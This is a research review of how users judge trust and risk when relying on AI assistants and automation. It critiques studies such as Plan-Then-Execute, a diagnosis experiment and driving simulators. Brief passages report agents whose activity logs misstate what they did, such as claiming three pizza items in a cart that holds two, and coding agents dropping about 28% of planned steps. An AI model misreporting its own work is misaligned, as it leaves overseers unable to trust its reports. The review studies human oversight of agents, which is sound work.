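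Users learn little about rare failures from their own experience, even if they pay careful attention. If an assistant makes a disastrous payment once in 500 attempts, about 89% of users will get through 60 payments without seeing one. Most users will therefore underestimate the risk, while the 11% who see a failure may overestimate it.

A feeling of control is reasonable when the user can spot an error and stop or reverse it in time. Two users may feel equally in control because they have the same stop button, even if one catches 90% of errors before they do harm and the other catches only 9%, as Huang and colleagues estimated for their clinician. In the model from earlier, the share of errors caught is also the share of expected loss removed.

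People can also feel in control of something they can't influence. Ellen Langer's *The Illusion of Control* (1975) describes an office sweepstake in which some workers chose their own $1 ticket and others were handed one. When later asked to sell, those who had chosen their ticket wanted $8.67 on average and the others wanted $1.96, although choosing a ticket didn't improve its chances of winning. Picking an assistant's voice or pressing the button that starts a payment may give users a similar feeling of control. That feeling would be a useful guide to actual risk only if the same step gave them a chance to catch a mistake.

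### Beliefs carried over between tasks

Experience with an assistant can also mislead when it comes from a different task. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, participants carried over part of their estimate of the AI's accuracy from one task to the next. The AI was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about images. Each participant did ten rounds of every task, in an order that varied between people. After each round, they saw the correct answer and then estimated how likely the AI was to get the next one right.

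The researchers compared these estimates with what Bayes' rule prescribes. Their version treats a belief as if it rested on some number of imagined earlier rounds, n. After the t-th real round, the belief should move by

(f − m) / (n + t),

where m is the belief before that round, written as a proportion, and f is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. A person with a large n is hard to sway. Take someone who starts out believing that the AI is right 70% of the time, with n = 9. If the AI gets the first round wrong, the formula gives −0.70/10, so the belief should fall by 7 points to 63%. In the main analysis, participants moved by 52% of the prescribed amount, which in this example would leave the belief at about 66%.

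To find each person's n, Biswas and colleagues asked participants at the start of a task what they would believe if the AI's next answer were right, and what they would believe if it were wrong. Participants' beliefs changed about half as much as their answers implied they should. But people find hypothetical questions like these difficult, and random error in the answers would also make them look slower to learn than they were, so the true figure may be closer to 100%.

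The researchers' rational benchmark was for people to reset their beliefs about the AI completely between tasks. This is too strict, since some carry-over is reasonable, but carrying over 3 to 4 points in every 10 is a lot. Even at the lower figure, two people who finished a task believing that the AI was 80% and 40% accurate would start the next one 12 percentage points apart. If the next task were paying card bills, with a loss of $400 for each mistake, the person with the lower estimate would expect to lose $48 more per payment. Once the researchers accounted for what participants believed, the AI's actual accuracy on the previous task made no further difference.

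General trust in automation also affected participants' first estimates of the AI's accuracy, which were about 8 points higher for each extra point on a five-point trust scale. Participants made these estimates before seeing the AI do the task, and a person's general attitude to automation is hardly evidence about a particular assistant.

The experiment measured beliefs about accuracy rather than perceived risk, but accuracy is half of the risk calculation. Participants also had unusually good feedback, since they found out after every round whether the AI had been right. Someone whose assistant pays the wrong amount may not find out for a month, so a mistaken belief carried over from another task could last much longer.

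### An adviser called David

Designers can also make an assistant seem more or less human, and a friendly manner might make its advice seem safer. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (Reani, He and Bao, 2026) tested this with a simulated financial adviser, which gave participants a recommendation when they asked how to invest their savings. The adviser had eight versions, which varied in picture (a photo of a person or an image of a computer), name (David or a numbered bot) and writing style (warm and chatty or distant and procedural). Each of the 1,256 participants who passed the attention checks saw one version.

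Participants then rated how human-like the adviser seemed and how risky it would be to follow its recommendation. They also rated their cognitive trust, which concerns the adviser's competence and reliability, and their affective trust, which concerns its warmth and goodwill. Participants rated their own financial knowledge. The risk rating came from a single question, and the investment was hypothetical.

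Reani and colleagues concluded that human-likeness reduces perceived risk by increasing trust. They estimated this indirect effect by multiplying the link between human-likeness and trust by the link between trust and perceived risk. Through cognitive trust, each extra point of human-likeness was associated with a perceived risk 0.093 points lower on a seven-point scale among people who rated their financial knowledge as low, and 0.060 points lower among those who rated it as high. The abstract describes the indirect effect as positive for the high-knowledge group, but in the results it is negative for both groups.

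With trust held constant, human-likeness was also directly linked to higher perceived risk among knowledgeable participants, by 0.161 points for each point of human-likeness. Among people with low knowledge, this link was small and not statistically significant. Overall, participants who found the adviser more human-like rated its recommendation as slightly riskier, with a correlation of 0.10. So although the indirect effect is negative, these results don't show that people who saw the adviser as more human-like felt safer. Reani and colleagues suggest that experts may take warmth as a sign of salesmanship or poor rigour. This is plausible, but in several versions of the analysis the direct link did not differ significantly between the two groups.

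Self-rated knowledge is also hard to interpret. Participants who rated their knowledge higher reported more of both kinds of trust, saw assistants as more human-like, and perceived more risk. Real expertise might explain this pattern, but so might a habit of choosing higher numbers on every scale.

### Whether the experiment shows that trust lowers risk

The researchers randomised the design of the adviser, so the causal claim depends on the effects of that design. The design had a small effect on how human the adviser seemed. The chatty style added 0.29 points on the seven-point scale and the photo added 0.20, while the name made almost no difference. But neither kind of trust differed significantly between the eight versions. The paper does not report whether perceived risk differed between them. That comparison would be the most direct test of whether human-like design makes advice seem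 safer.

The indirect effect is based on participants' ratings of human-likeness, which were not randomised, instead of the design they were assigned. Someone who generally likes AI might find the adviser more human and trust it more without either causing the other. Reani and colleagues argue that the ratings capture how strongly the design affected each person, but they also capture everything else that affects how human a person finds a chatbot.

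The link between trust and perceived risk has the same problem. The correlation between cognitive trust and perceived risk, calculated from the paper's correlations with human-likeness held constant, is about −0.17. A correlation has no direction, so the number would be the same if seeing more risk lowered trust. Participants rated everything in one session, after they had received the recommendation, so the timing doesn't show which came first. Reani and colleagues accept in their limitations that the analysis does not establish a causal order, although elsewhere they write as if it did.

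Even if human-likeness does affect perceived risk, rather than the reverse, the measured effect is too small for users to notice. The chatty style raised human-likeness by 0.29 points, and each point lowered perceived risk by 0.093 points among people with low knowledge, which implies a fall of about 0.03 points on a seven-point scale. A more convincing human voice or a longer relationship with the assistant might have a bigger effect. Any such effect would be a distortion, because a company can make an assistant chattier without improving its advice.

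An earlier experiment by Kim and McGill, which Reani and colleagues describe, suggests that human features might not always change perceived risk in the same direction. Giving a gambling machine such features made it seem riskier to people who felt powerless and less risky to those who felt powerful. A human-like assistant might similarly reassure people who feel in charge of it and worry those who don't.

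### Which comes first

Researchers had debated whether trust comes before perceived risk long before AI assistants. Michael Siegrist argued that it does in *The Influence of Trust and Perceptions of Risks and Benefits on the Acceptance of Gene Technology* (2000). Most people can't assess gene technology themselves, so they rely on whether they trust the scientists and companies behind it. Trust makes the benefits seem larger and the risks smaller, and these judgements determine whether people accept the technology. Most users of AI assistants also can't inspect the system, so they have to rely on what they think of it or its maker.

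*Trust in Risk Regulation* (Poortinga and Pidgeon, 2005) used three sets of British survey data to test whether trust in regulators shapes people's views of genetically modified food or reflects a general attitude they already hold. The results fitted the second explanation better. People seemed to decide first whether the food was acceptable, and their trust in regulators expressed that view. A general good or bad feeling also accounted for much of the overlap between trust, perceived risk and perceived benefit, as the affect heuristic would predict.

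These were also surveys, so they show which account better fits people's answers, but not what would happen if someone's trust changed. Genetically modified food may also favour the general-attitude account, because people had little experience that could correct their general impression of it. A user who has read a year of card statements has better evidence, so attitude probably matters most for people who are new to an assistant.

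Perceived risk may also lower trust. A user might trust an assistant with their bills, then start to doubt it when they notice that the next bill is for $5,000. If a user has just watched the assistant make a mistake, it may not be useful to ask which change came first, because the mistake is a reason both to trust the assistant less and to see more risk.

That last case is a problem for experiments as well. The obvious way to raise trust is to show people a better record, but a better record also means a lower actual risk, so perceived risk should fall on any account. A cleaner experiment would tell every participant the same failure rate, for example that the assistant gets 2 in 100 payments wrong, and then change one other thing at a time. The three accounts predict different results:

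| What changes | If trust lowers perceived risk | If perceived risk lowers trust | If a general attitude drives both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The payment is larger | Risk rises, trust stays the same | Risk rises, trust falls | Risk rises, trust stays the same |
| The assistant's maker has a better reputation | Trust rises, risk falls | Trust rises, risk stays the same | Trust rises, risk falls and benefits seem larger |
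| The assistant saves more time | Neither changes | Neither changes | Trust rises, risk falls |

If trust fell when the payment was larger and rose when the assistant saved more time, both perceived risk and general attitude would be affecting it. The predictions assume that a large payment doesn't worsen people's general attitude to the assistant, so the researchers should measure how much participants like it. They should ask some participants about trust and others about risk, because people who answer both questions may adjust one answer to fit the other.

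Participants who believe a stated failure rate may have little reason to let a maker's reputation affect their trust, so the changes would have to be substantial. Researchers would need more than 50,000 people in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as the 0.03 points calculated for the chatty adviser.

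## An experiment with an assistant that plans and acts

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) is a much smaller study, but it can still test whether users' sense of risk rises when an assistant is about to fail. It measured perceived risk, trust and performance while 248 people worked through six everyday tasks with an agent that first wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out one action at a time. The researchers expected users who took part in the planning or the execution to trust the agent more appropriately and get better results.

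The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, so its error rates are out of date. The study is still useful for its findings on how people reacted to the errors, because those reactions may have changed less than the errors have.

### What users could control

He and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, an online platform, and divided them into four groups. In the fully automatic group (63 people), the agent wrote and carried out the plan without user input. Another 64 people had to accept the plan but could intervene in its execution, 61 could edit the plan but not intervene in its execution, and 60 could do both. This 2 × 2 design lets researchers estimate the effects of the two kinds of involvement separately.

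People who could edit the plan saw it as a numbered list. They could rewrite, add or delete steps, or split a step in two. Splitting mattered because the agent turned each main step into exactly one action, so if a step called for two actions, the agent would skip one. A tutorial explained this rule.

People who could intervene in the execution saw each action, such as creating an alarm for a certain time, before the agent took it. They could let the agent proceed, type feedback to get a new proposal, or override it by picking an action from a list and filling in the details themselves. If they disliked the result, they could ask the agent to try the step again, but they couldn't go back and change the plan.

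Most people used these controls. Of the 121 who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one, and of the 124 who could intervene during execution, 114 changed at least one action. They overrode the agent by hand 445 times and gave it written feedback 254 times. If involvement made little difference to the results, low use of the controls doesn't explain why.

### The six tasks

The tasks came from UltraTool, a set of problems for testing how well language models use software tools. To choose them, He and colleagues ran a pilot in which ten people worked on ten candidate tasks and rated the risk they perceived in each "when relying on this daily AI assistant", from 1 to 5. Nine of the ten passed the attention checks. The researchers labeled the five tasks that these nine people rated riskiest as high-risk and the other five as low-risk, so the labels are relative to the ten candidates. They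 then picked three tasks from each group.

The pilot question also combines situational and relational risk, since it covers both the task and relying on the assistant to do it. This may explain why booking a television repair counted as high-risk and booking return flights as low-risk, even though booking the wrong flight would usually cost more than a mistake in a repair appointment. If the pilot participants saw the agent mishandle the repair booking, their ratings may already have reflected its mistakes.

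The table shows the faults and the results for the fully automatic group. The share of people who trusted each plan follows from the calibration scores that He and colleagues report.

| Task | Pilot risk | Fault | Trusted the plan | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Buy euros, then sell dollars | High | The plan puts both transactions in one step, so the agent makes only the first | 89% | 0% |
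| 2. Check and pay a credit card debt | High | The plan leaves out looking up the full card number | 79% | 78% |
| 3. Book a television repair | High | The plan has an unnecessary last step, which can lead the agent to book twice | 90% | 44% |
| 4. Set and change alarms | Low | None | 94% | 95% |
| 5. Book return flights | Low | None | 87% | 98% |
| 6. Plan a trip to Japan | Low | The plan is correct, but the agent usually picks the wrong itinerary | 81% | 6% |

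He and colleagues balanced the set with three faulty plans and three correct ones, but all the faulty plans were for high-risk tasks and all the correct ones were for low-risk tasks. Any difference between the high-risk and low-risk tasks could come from the risk, the quality of the plans or both.

The stakes were also imaginary, because the agent worked in a simulation and nobody could lose the $12,000 in the credit card task. Participants earned a bonus of 5p for each high-quality plan and each correct result in any task, so a failed card payment cost them the same as a failed alarm.

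### How the study scored trust

After seeing the plan, and again after the execution, participants answered yes or no to whether they trusted it to give a correct outcome. The researchers rated each plan from 1 to 5, where 5 meant that it covered every requirement and gave all the necessary details. They then scored each answer about a plan as follows:

calibrated trust = 1 if the user trusts a plan rated 5 or distrusts a plan rated below 5, and 0 otherwise.

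The execution score works the same way, but compares the user's answer with whether the result was correct. For example, a user who does not trust the faulty plan for the currency exchange scores 1, and one who trusts it scores 0.

Half of the original plans were correct, so a user who trusted all six, trusted none, or decided by coin toss would average 0.50. The score rises above 0.50 only if users trust the correct plans more often than the faulty ones.

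### What involvement changed

The average score for trust in the plan was 0.51 in the fully automatic group and 0.50 in each of the others. In the fully automatic group, an average of 86% of people trusted the faulty plans and 87% trusted the correct ones. They barely distinguished between the two, so their trust had almost no resolution, in Lee and See's terms. Editing a plan did not help people judge it. It significantly changed calibration only on the alarm task, where it made calibration worse.

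People were somewhat better at judging the execution than the plan. The average scores were between 0.64 and 0.66 in all four groups, whereas trusting every result would have scored 0.54 in the fully automatic group. On the currency task, the share of that group who withheld trust rose from 11% after the plan to 48% after the execution. Just over half still trusted the result, although the agent had made only one of the two transactions. Intervening in the execution made no significant difference to the average scores either.

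Involvement did improve results where users could fix a particular mistake. On the currency task, nobody got a correct result with the original plan, compared with 10% to 13% of people who could edit it. On the Japan trip, 6% of the fully automatic group got the right itinerary, compared with 23% of those who could intervene during execution. Both differences were statistically significant, but most people in the more successful groups still failed.

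These figures give a rough idea of how many errors users catch. On the Japan trip, 94 of every 100 tasks would have failed without intervention, and intervening rescued about 17 of those 94, or 18%. In the earlier card payment example, checking was worthwhile only if the user caught at least 86% of errors.

That model also assumes that checking never introduces an error, but here it did. The original plan for the alarms was perfect, but its average rating fell to 4.3 in the group that could edit only the plan. That group got correct results 75% of the time, compared with 95% for the fully automatic group. Editing also made the plans for the flights, the Japan trip and the television repair worse.

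The gains and losses roughly cancelled out. The fully automatic group got correct results on 54% of tasks and the group with both kinds of control on 56%, which was not a significant difference. He and colleagues also report an analysis that excludes cases where a user made the plan worse, in which the group with both kinds of control reached 58%. This exclusion is reasonable for studying the execution stage on its own, but it overstates the overall benefit of user involvement because it leaves out some of the harm that involvement does.

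People who edited plans also reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and those who intervened in the execution reported more effort. The researchers paid the group with both kinds of control for 10 minutes more than the 30 they had expected the study to take. Involvement in planning or execution lowered people's confidence in that stage. The agent failed on about half of the tasks, so lower confidence could have been an improvement, but it didn't help people tell which plans or results were wrong.

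### Plausible but wrong plans

He and colleagues suggest that people trusted the faulty plans because the plans looked right. These had a clear, logical structure and covered most of what the user had asked for. One participant admitted they had "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

Some of the plans were arguably fine. The currency plan lists buying €10,000 and then selling $5,000, with the right amounts in the right order, and a bank clerk could have followed it. It failed because the software turned each main step into a single action. To distrust the plan, a user had to remember that rule from the tutorial and notice that it applied. This is more a problem with what Lee and See call process, meaning how the automation works, than with the user's common sense. He and colleagues propose showing the predicted action next to each step. In the currency task, users could then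 have seen that a step with two transactions led to only one action.

People can also misjudge which plans will help them when they carry out the plans themselves, so the problem is not limited to agents. In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) had 126 people answer 300 multi-step questions with the help of plans written by language models, and collected 4,388 attempts to use a plan and 5,584 comparisons between plans. People were about as successful with plans they liked as with plans they disliked. They tended to prefer plans that were brief and similar to the question, but neither feature predicted success.

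A reasonable-looking process can also make a wrong answer more convincing. Participants in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* who accepted an incorrect answer often justified this by saying the agent had taken a "reasonable" approach. The paper compared three ways to summarise the agent's work, and people found the fewest errors with the flowchart, which focused most on the overall process. When an agent ordering a pizza reported adding three items to the cart, one participant believed the log, although the browser showed only two. Each of the studies had only 12 participants, so the comparison between the summaries is tentative.

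Letting people revise a plan might make them trust it more without helping them judge it. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, tested this with 30 people and plans for a robot moving balls between rooms. The language model's plans were wrong half the time. When participants could pick a line and have the model rewrite the plan from there, they gave it an average trust rating of 4.45 out of 7, compared with 3.85 without this option. They judged an average of 1.38 out of 2 plans correctly, compared with 1.52 without it. Neither difference was significant, and the trust ratings aren't fully comparable because participants using the basic version had just learned whether its plan was correct, whereas those who asked for a rewrite had only seen the new plan.

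The wording of the main finding in *Plan-Then-Execute* has caused some confusion. Its abstract says that users can "easily mistrust" agents whose plans seem plausible. "Mistrust" usually means a lack of trust, but here it means misplaced trust. The introduction explains that plausible plans can mislead users into trusting an agent that is wrong. Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating or Doing?*, cite the study as showing that trust diminishes easily when a plan is only superficially plausible, which is close to the opposite. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, repeat the word "mistrust" in a sentence that a reader could take either way.

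### A problem with the calibration score

Participants said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome, but He and colleagues scored their answers against the plan's quality, which did not always match the outcome. In the fully automatic group, the faulty plan for the credit card produced a correct result 78% of the time, and the perfect plan for the Japan trip only 6% of the time. A user who trusted the credit card plan and distrusted the Japan plan would probably have been right about both outcomes but would have scored 0 on both.

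He and colleagues write in an appendix that the missing look-up prevents the agent from carrying out the whole credit card task correctly, which is hard to reconcile with a success rate of 78%. The Japan plan told the agent to ask the user to choose an itinerary. In the automatic version, the agent chose one itself, so a user could not tell from the plan that the choice would go wrong.

A hypothetical user in the fully automatic group who knows each task's success rate and predicts the more likely outcome would trust the plans for the card, the alarms and the flights and distrust the other three. This user would be right about the outcome 87% of the time on average but would have a calibration score of only 0.67. A user who recognised every faulty plan would have a perfect score of 1.00 but would be right about the outcome only 63% of the time.

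Scoring people against outcomes would hardly change the average score. Everyone in the fully automatic group saw the same plan for a given task, so their trust probably didn't depend on how their own run would turn out. If so, they were right about the outcome 53% of the time, compared with their reported score of 0.51. But the scores for individual tasks would change a lot, with the credit card task rising from 0.21 to about 0.66 and the Japan trip falling from 0.81 to about 0.23. The results therefore still support the conclusion that people judged plans badly, but not the conclusion that they judged them well on low-risk tasks and badly on high-risk ones.

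The score is also hard to interpret when users can intervene. Someone who notices the unnecessary step in the repair plan may trust the plan to lead to a correct outcome because they intend to block the second booking. Their trust would score 0 even though it reflects good judgement.

### What perceived risk was related to

Participants also rated the risk of each task from 1 to 5. He and colleagues report rank correlations between these ratings and the other measures. Rank correlations compare the order of the values instead of their size.

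| Measure | Correlation with perceived risk |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the plan | −0.532 |
| Trust in the plan | −0.293 |
| Trust in the execution | −0.160 |
| Plan quality | −0.141 |
| Correct result | −0.110 |
| Calibrated trust in the plan | −0.102 |
| Calibrated trust in the execution | 0.000 |

Perceived risk was much more closely related to what users thought of the plan than to how good the plan was or whether the task succeeded. Perceived risk tended to be higher when the result was wrong, but its correlation with correct results was very weak (−0.110), so the ratings would be a poor way to decide which tasks to check for errors.

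He and colleagues think the ratings went up because users "may only notice the risks" when a plan is relatively poor. If so, perceived risk responds to the assistant's failures, which would be encouraging. But a participant who never read the plans and rated anything involving a bank account as risky would also give higher ratings to the tasks with faulty plans. The design can't distinguish this participant from one who spotted the faults.

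The trust ratings also count against this explanation. If people had noticed that the plans were poor, they should have trusted them less, but trust in the plan had a correlation of only 0.056 with plan quality. The trust question was yes-or-no, which could hide some unease. People also rated their confidence in the plan on a five-point scale, and its correlation with plan quality was slightly higher, at 0.137, but even this could be a response to the larger sums of money. The ratings might also reflect the agent's visible failures instead of its plans, since the researchers say only that they collected them "along with each task", which could mean after the execution.

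The negative correlation between perceived risk and calibrated trust in the plan might suggest that worrying about risk makes people worse judges. He and colleagues rightly caution that it doesn't show that perceived risk is harmful. In fact, a correlation of about this size would be expected from the choice of tasks. About 86% of people trusted the plan and 14% didn't, whether it was correct or faulty. People who trust a plan score 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is faulty, and people who distrust it score the reverse. If perceived risk lowers trust equally for correct and faulty plans, its correlation with calibrated trust should be roughly

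(0.86 − 0.14) × (−0.141) = −0.10,

which is almost exactly what the researchers found. The result therefore fits a simple explanation: people saw slightly more risk in the tasks that had faulty plans, and nearly everyone trusted the plans anyway.

Differences between people could account for much of the correlation between perceived risk and trust. The analysis pools six ratings from each of 248 people, and someone who is wary of AI may report high risk and low trust on every task. People more inclined to trust automation in general reported less risk on average (a correlation of −0.363) and more trust in the agent (0.698 on one scale). When Dizon and colleagues let people choose between doing tasks themselves and asking an agent, differences between individuals accounted for about half of the variation in how much they used the agent. A pooled correlation of −0.293 could therefore arise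 even if nobody trusted the agent less on tasks they saw as riskier.

Researchers could check some of this without a new experiment, because the data are public in *User Interaction Dataset for CHI 2025 paper "Plan-Then-Execute"* (2025). They could compare each person's rating for a task with that person's average, which would remove differences in general wariness. They could also look at one task at a time. The repair task succeeded in just under half of the fully automatic runs, so if ratings were higher in the runs that failed, the difference couldn't come from the type of task. Even then, the ratings might not be an early warning, because people may have given them after seeing the failure.

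He and colleagues recommend that workflows let users take control of the planning or execution according to how much risk they perceive. This may make sense when the possible loss is large, but their experiment gives it little support. Losses were the same for every task, and perceived risk did not correlate with whether people judged the execution correctly.

### A repeat with current models

Current models would make few of the mistakes that GPT-3.5-turbo made on these tasks, so a repeat of the study would need harder tasks or deliberate faults. If an agent failed on 2% of tasks, a study of the same size would contain only about 30 failures in 1,488 attempts, and a user who trusted everything would score 0.98. Researchers should report how often people trust correct work separately from how often they trust faulty work, because an average would hide how people respond to the rare failures.

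The most important change would be to vary the stakes and the quality of the plan independently. For example, each participant could see card payments of $5 and $5,000, half of them with a correct plan and half with one that draws on the wrong account. Higher perceived risk with the faulty plan at both amounts would support He and colleagues' explanation. Experiments that manipulate risk directly already vary the stakes, but here the participants' bonus should also depend on the amount, so that they have something to lose.

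A repeat should also score trust against outcomes, because agents often don't follow their plans. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, analysed 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents. In the 2,646 sessions with a usable plan, agents dropped an average of 27.7% of the planned steps. Straying further from the plan didn't predict whether the developer later changed or removed the agent's code (odds ratio 1.00, 95% confidence interval 0.74 to 1.35), though a modest effect in either direction is still possible. Developers also change code for reasons other than errors, but the result suggests that judging the quality of a plan is a poor substitute for checking what the agent did.

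Researchers could ask participants to estimate the agent's chance of success from 0% to 100%, instead of asking for a yes or no, and run each plan many times to find its true success rate. An estimate of 80% for the credit card plan would then count as accurate if the plan succeeded in about 80% of runs. Separate questions about the chance of failure and the size of the loss would show which of them a high risk rating reflects. Asking before participants see the plan, after they see it and after the agent carries it out would show when the rating changes.

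The faults should be ones that a careful user could find by reading the plan, such as a wrong account or a missing payment, rather than ones that depend on how the software divides plans into actions. Users should also be able to return to the plan during execution, as some other designs for joint planning allow. In the original study, a user who realised halfway through the currency exchange that the plan lacked a step for the second transaction could not fix it.

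## Experiments that raise the risk

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, people who saw more risk tended to trust the agent's plan less, but the riskier tasks were also the ones with faulty plans. Other researchers set the level of risk themselves, and their results seem to conflict. In a driving simulator, people under high risk trusted the automation much less and watched it more. In a diagnosis task, higher stakes did not change trust, but people followed wrong advice more often.

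### Higher stakes in a diagnosis task

In *Raising the Stakes*, Johnson (2026) asked 52 people to diagnose computer-generated creatures made of blocks. Participants looked at a mock X-ray of each creature and decided whether it was healthy or had at least two symptoms of an invented bone disease. They judged 40 images alone, then the same 40 in a different order with recommendations from an AI, which was right on 28 of them (70%). They had some idea of its accuracy because they had practised on 20 other images and seen the correct answers.

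Johnson randomly assigned 24 people to low stakes and 28 to raised stakes. The low-stakes group read that the disease was mild and were promised a £1.50 bonus, which would shrink if their accuracy fell below 75% and disappear at 60%. The raised-stakes group read that the disease was life-threatening and its treatment invasive, and saw an on-screen warning. They were promised a £4.50 bonus, which would shrink if their accuracy fell below 90% and disappear at 75%. Everyone received £4.50 in the end.

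These rules gave the raised-stakes group a good reason not to copy the AI. A participant who copied it every time would have been 70% accurate. If the bonus shrank steadily between the two limits, that participant would have earned £1 under low stakes and nothing under raised stakes.

Johnson expected the raised-stakes group to take longer, rely less on wrong advice, diagnose more accurately and trust the AI less. They did take longer when they had the AI's help, by 0.44 standard deviations. But they gave the wrong diagnosis more often when the AI was wrong (r = 0.27, a small to medium effect). They were no more accurate overall, and median trust was 3.38 in both groups.

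The unchanged trust makes sense, because the AI was equally reliable in both groups. However, the groups were so small that the experiment would probably miss a drop in trust of half a standard deviation.

It is also unclear how different the stakes felt to the two groups. Participants rated the importance of the diagnosis on a five-point scale, and the median was 5 in both groups. Because 5 was the highest possible rating, the money and the warning may have made the stakes feel higher without changing the median. But Johnson reported no measure of perceived risk, so the longer decision times are the main sign that raising the stakes had any effect.

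### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Over-reliance as Johnson measures it includes cases where the participant would have made the same mistake alone. To isolate the influence of the advice, Johnson looks at the images on which a participant's first diagnosis differed from the AI's. There were only two possible diagnoses, so exactly one of them was right. This gives two measures:

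- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the user switched to the AI's answer, out of those where the user was wrong at first and the AI was right.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which the user kept their own answer, out of those where the user was right at first and the AI was wrong.

Suppose a user disagrees with the AI on 15 images, and the AI is right on 10 of them. If the user switches to the AI's answer on 6 of those 10, their relative AI reliance is 0.6. If they keep their own answer on 2 of the other 5, their relative self-reliance is 0.4.

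These scores have to be read together. A user who always copies the AI scores 1 and 0, and one who always ignores it scores 0 and 1. The user in the example followed the AI in 60% of disagreements, both when it was right and when it was wrong, and so scores 0.6 and 0.4. All three totals are 1 because none of these users follows the AI more often when it is right. A user who can tell good advice from bad should have a total above 1.

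Median relative AI reliance was 0.61 under low stakes and 0.67 under raised stakes. Median relative self-reliance was 0.42 and 0.33, which brings the totals to 1.03 and 1.00. Adding medians is only a rough guide, but totals near 1 suggest that neither group could tell when to switch to the AI's answer. The raised-stakes group may just have followed the AI slightly more often, whether or not it was right. Neither difference between the groups was statistically significant, although the one in self-reliance came close (p = 0.054).

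Leaning towards the AI can be sensible for someone less accurate than it, even though they then accept more wrong advice. The scores also count every changed answer as a response to the AI, but some participants would probably have changed their minds on a second look at a difficult image without any advice.

### Time and stakes

Johnson also modelled how the time participants spent on an image related to their final answer. Under low stakes, those who took longer tended to stay with their own judgement. An extra standard deviation of time was associated with roughly triple the odds of keeping a correct diagnosis when the AI was wrong (odds ratio 3.09), but also with lower odds of accepting correct advice (odds ratio 0.58).

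The raised stakes changed the first of these relationships. Johnson concludes that, under raised stakes, people deferred more to wrong advice as they took longer. The estimates suggest something milder. The interaction between time and stakes has an odds ratio of 0.32, and multiplying it by the low-stakes figure gives

3.09 × 0.32 = 0.99.

If low stakes are the model's baseline, as its labels suggest, people in the low-stakes group who took longer were more likely to keep a correct diagnosis despite wrong advice. On that reading, time had almost no relationship with keeping a correct diagnosis in the raised-stakes group. Johnson did not assign the decision times, so they may partly reflect which images people found difficult.

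Extra effort can improve decisions in other tasks. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) cites an experiment by Stone and Ziebart in which people whose pay depended on performance took longer, examined more information and chose more accurately than people who were paid at random. Johnson suggests that the participants who diagnosed unfamiliar creatures found it hard to check their own diagnoses and so deferred to the AI under pressure.

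### A low-risk and a high-risk drive

In the simulator study by Ebinger and colleagues, drivers could see the automation make mistakes. They made two 33 km motorway trips in a self-driving car and could watch YouTube on a tablet as long as they remained responsible for safety. The first trip was sunny and uneventful. The second had heavy rain, four slight swerves and the threat of losing half their pay.

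| Average per drive | Low risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, from 1 to 7 | 5.72 | 3.77 |
| Manual takeovers | 1.32 | 3.32 |
| Share of time looking at the video | 42% | 27% |

All three differences were statistically significant, and trust fell by about 1.8 standard deviations. Johnson's study would almost certainly have detected a fall that large, even with its small groups.

All participants did the low-risk drive first. Ebinger and colleagues argue that this can't explain the result, because people usually trust automation more as they use it, which would have raised trust on the second drive. That is a fair answer to one kind of order effect, but drivers may also have taken over more often on the second drive because they were more comfortable with the simulator or bored with the video.

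The researchers also told participants that each drive used a different version of the automation. Drivers who saw the second version swerve therefore had good reason to think it was worse than the first. They rated their trust 10 and 90 seconds after each of the four swerves, so no rating seems to show how the rain and the money affected trust before the car first swerved.

A third drive gives a better idea of the effect of the swerves alone, because the researchers did not manipulate the weather or the pay. The car twice swerved strongly into the next lane for about 20 seconds, early in the drive for half of the participants and late for the others. Trust fell by an average of 31% after early swerves and 35% after late ones, which was not a significant difference. The fall from the low-risk to the high-risk drive was 34%. The comparison is loose, because the swerves on the third drive were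 stronger and the 34% is based on averages over whole drives. But it shows that signs of unreliability can lower trust this much without higher stakes.

In the early-failure group, trust was already rising 10 seconds after the second failure ended and later recovered fully. Drivers also went back to watching the road about as much as before. This was quick, considering that the car had left its lane twice and nobody had explained why or said that the fault was fixed. Ebinger and colleagues treat the slow return of trust as a problem because drivers lose the benefits of automation in the meantime. Whether trust returned too slowly depends on how likely another failure was, which the drivers couldn't know.

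### A hazard from outside the car

Trust can also rise after a frightening event if something other than the automation causes the danger. In the brain-imaging study *How Do Drivers Perceive Risks During Automated Driving Scenarios?*, an automated car carried participants through suburbs and a busy city centre until a truck suddenly came at them from a side road. The median risk rating was 3 out of 7 for the drive as a whole and 5.5 for the accident. Average trust still rose from 4.28 before the drive to 4.72 after it.

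The researchers measured blood oxygen in the front of the brain and found that it rose during the accident. They interpreted the rise as a sign that participants were assessing the risk and how well the car could handle it. But the same brain areas respond to surprise and fear, so the measurements don't show whether participants were judging the car or reacting to the truck.

The researchers say the car dealt with the hazard successfully, although it hit a garden fence while avoiding the truck. Participants may have thought this was a good result in the circumstances. But the study analysed only 20 people, and it had no comparison group with a calmer drive. Trust might have risen just as much without the truck, since participants gave their first rating before they had experienced the car.

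### Raising only the height of a fall

Ebinger and colleagues also cite an experiment by Hoesterey and Onnasch (2023) that comes much closer to changing the loss alone. In virtual reality, 65 people had to leave a small capsule and walk along a ramp to repair a machine. They first had to diagnose the atmosphere and apply the right protective coating to the ramp. With the wrong coating, the ramp would crack, and anyone who didn't get back in time would fall. The ramp was half a metre above the ground in some rounds and 70 metres in others, and the researchers balanced the order.

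One group had an aid that gave an exact diagnosis. The other had an aid that only narrowed down the options, so they had to check some readings themselves. Both aids were always right, but participants didn't know this. The researchers told them that the aid was very reliable and that they should still check it.

People felt more at risk at 70 metres than at half a metre but didn't trust the aids any less. Those whose aid gave an exact diagnosis checked more of the readings at 70 metres. Their checking dropped considerably over the experiment at half a metre, but much less at 70 metres. People with the other aid checked about the same amount at both heights.

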